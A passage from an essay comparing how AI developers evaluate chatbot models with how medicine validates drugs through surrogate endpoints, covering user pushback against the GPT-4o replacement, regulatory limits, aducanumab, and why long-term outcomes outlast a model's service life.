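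Users may resist a reversal, as the women who took bevacizumab did. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. Some may have been right that GPT-4o suited them better, but as with bevacizumab, the people who speak up are mostly those who feel they benefited.

Medicine has the advantage in the last two rows. An AI developer can usually decide whether to measure outcomes, what to measure and whether to publish the results. The FDA regulates some AI products as medical devices, but usually not general chatbots that people happen to ask about their health. The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to request the withdrawal of a general-purpose model and to fine a company that refuses. That power concerns breaches of the law and serious risks, so a finding that a model's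 higher grades brought users no benefit would not alone trigger it.

Even in medicine, a payer sometimes restricts a treatment that the regulator has approved. In 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains. Large trials of other drugs had already shown that clearing amyloid didn't reliably slow mental decline, and three of the FDA's advisers resigned in protest. Medicare then agreed to pay for such drugs only for patients in approved trials, and the manufacturer later took aducanumab off the market. Hospitals and insurers that buy AI systems could set a similar condition without waiting for a new law.

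### Outcomes that take years

A company can learn within a week whether a customer's problem stayed solved, and roll back a bad version while people are still using it. A week might also be enough to learn whether someone with a sudden headache went to hospital, if somebody followed up. But better advice about blood pressure would take years to show up as fewer strokes. Confirming the value of a research finding takes even longer in some fields, because it may depend on whether other laboratories can repeat the finding and build on it.

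AI models don't stay in use that long. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, updated it several times, and made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT in August 2025, 15 months after GPT-4o's release. A confirmatory trial of GPT-4o that took 3.1 years, the median for the cancer drugs, would have ended after most people had stopped using the model.

A developer could keep a random group of users on the old model for several years and compare them with everyone else. But the comparison would measure the combined effect of every update since the start, so good updates could hide a harmful one. Those users would also miss any improvements. If the developer instead moves everyone to the new model, both groups get the same advice from then on, and the difference between them will probably fade. Cancer trials lose information in the same way when patients in the control group switch to the drug being tested.

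Most of what people ask a chatbot has no tested surrogate, but for some health questions developers could use one that medicine has already tested. A trial of an AI system that helps people manage high blood pressure could measure their blood pressure after six months instead of waiting for strokes. The evidence that lower blood pressure prevents strokes comes from drug trials, so it would apply best if the system worked by getting people to take those drugs.

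A developer can still test the rubric with results that arrive after a model is no longer in use. If the model with the higher grade prevented more strokes, that would add one point to the plot of gains in grade against gains in outcome. The developer would need many such points, and would have to assume that the latest models follow the same line as older ones. Doctors can still rely on the 1994 simvastatin trial because the drug is the same molecule today, but few AI developers will still be using the same model, or even the same rubric, by the time a five-year trial ends.
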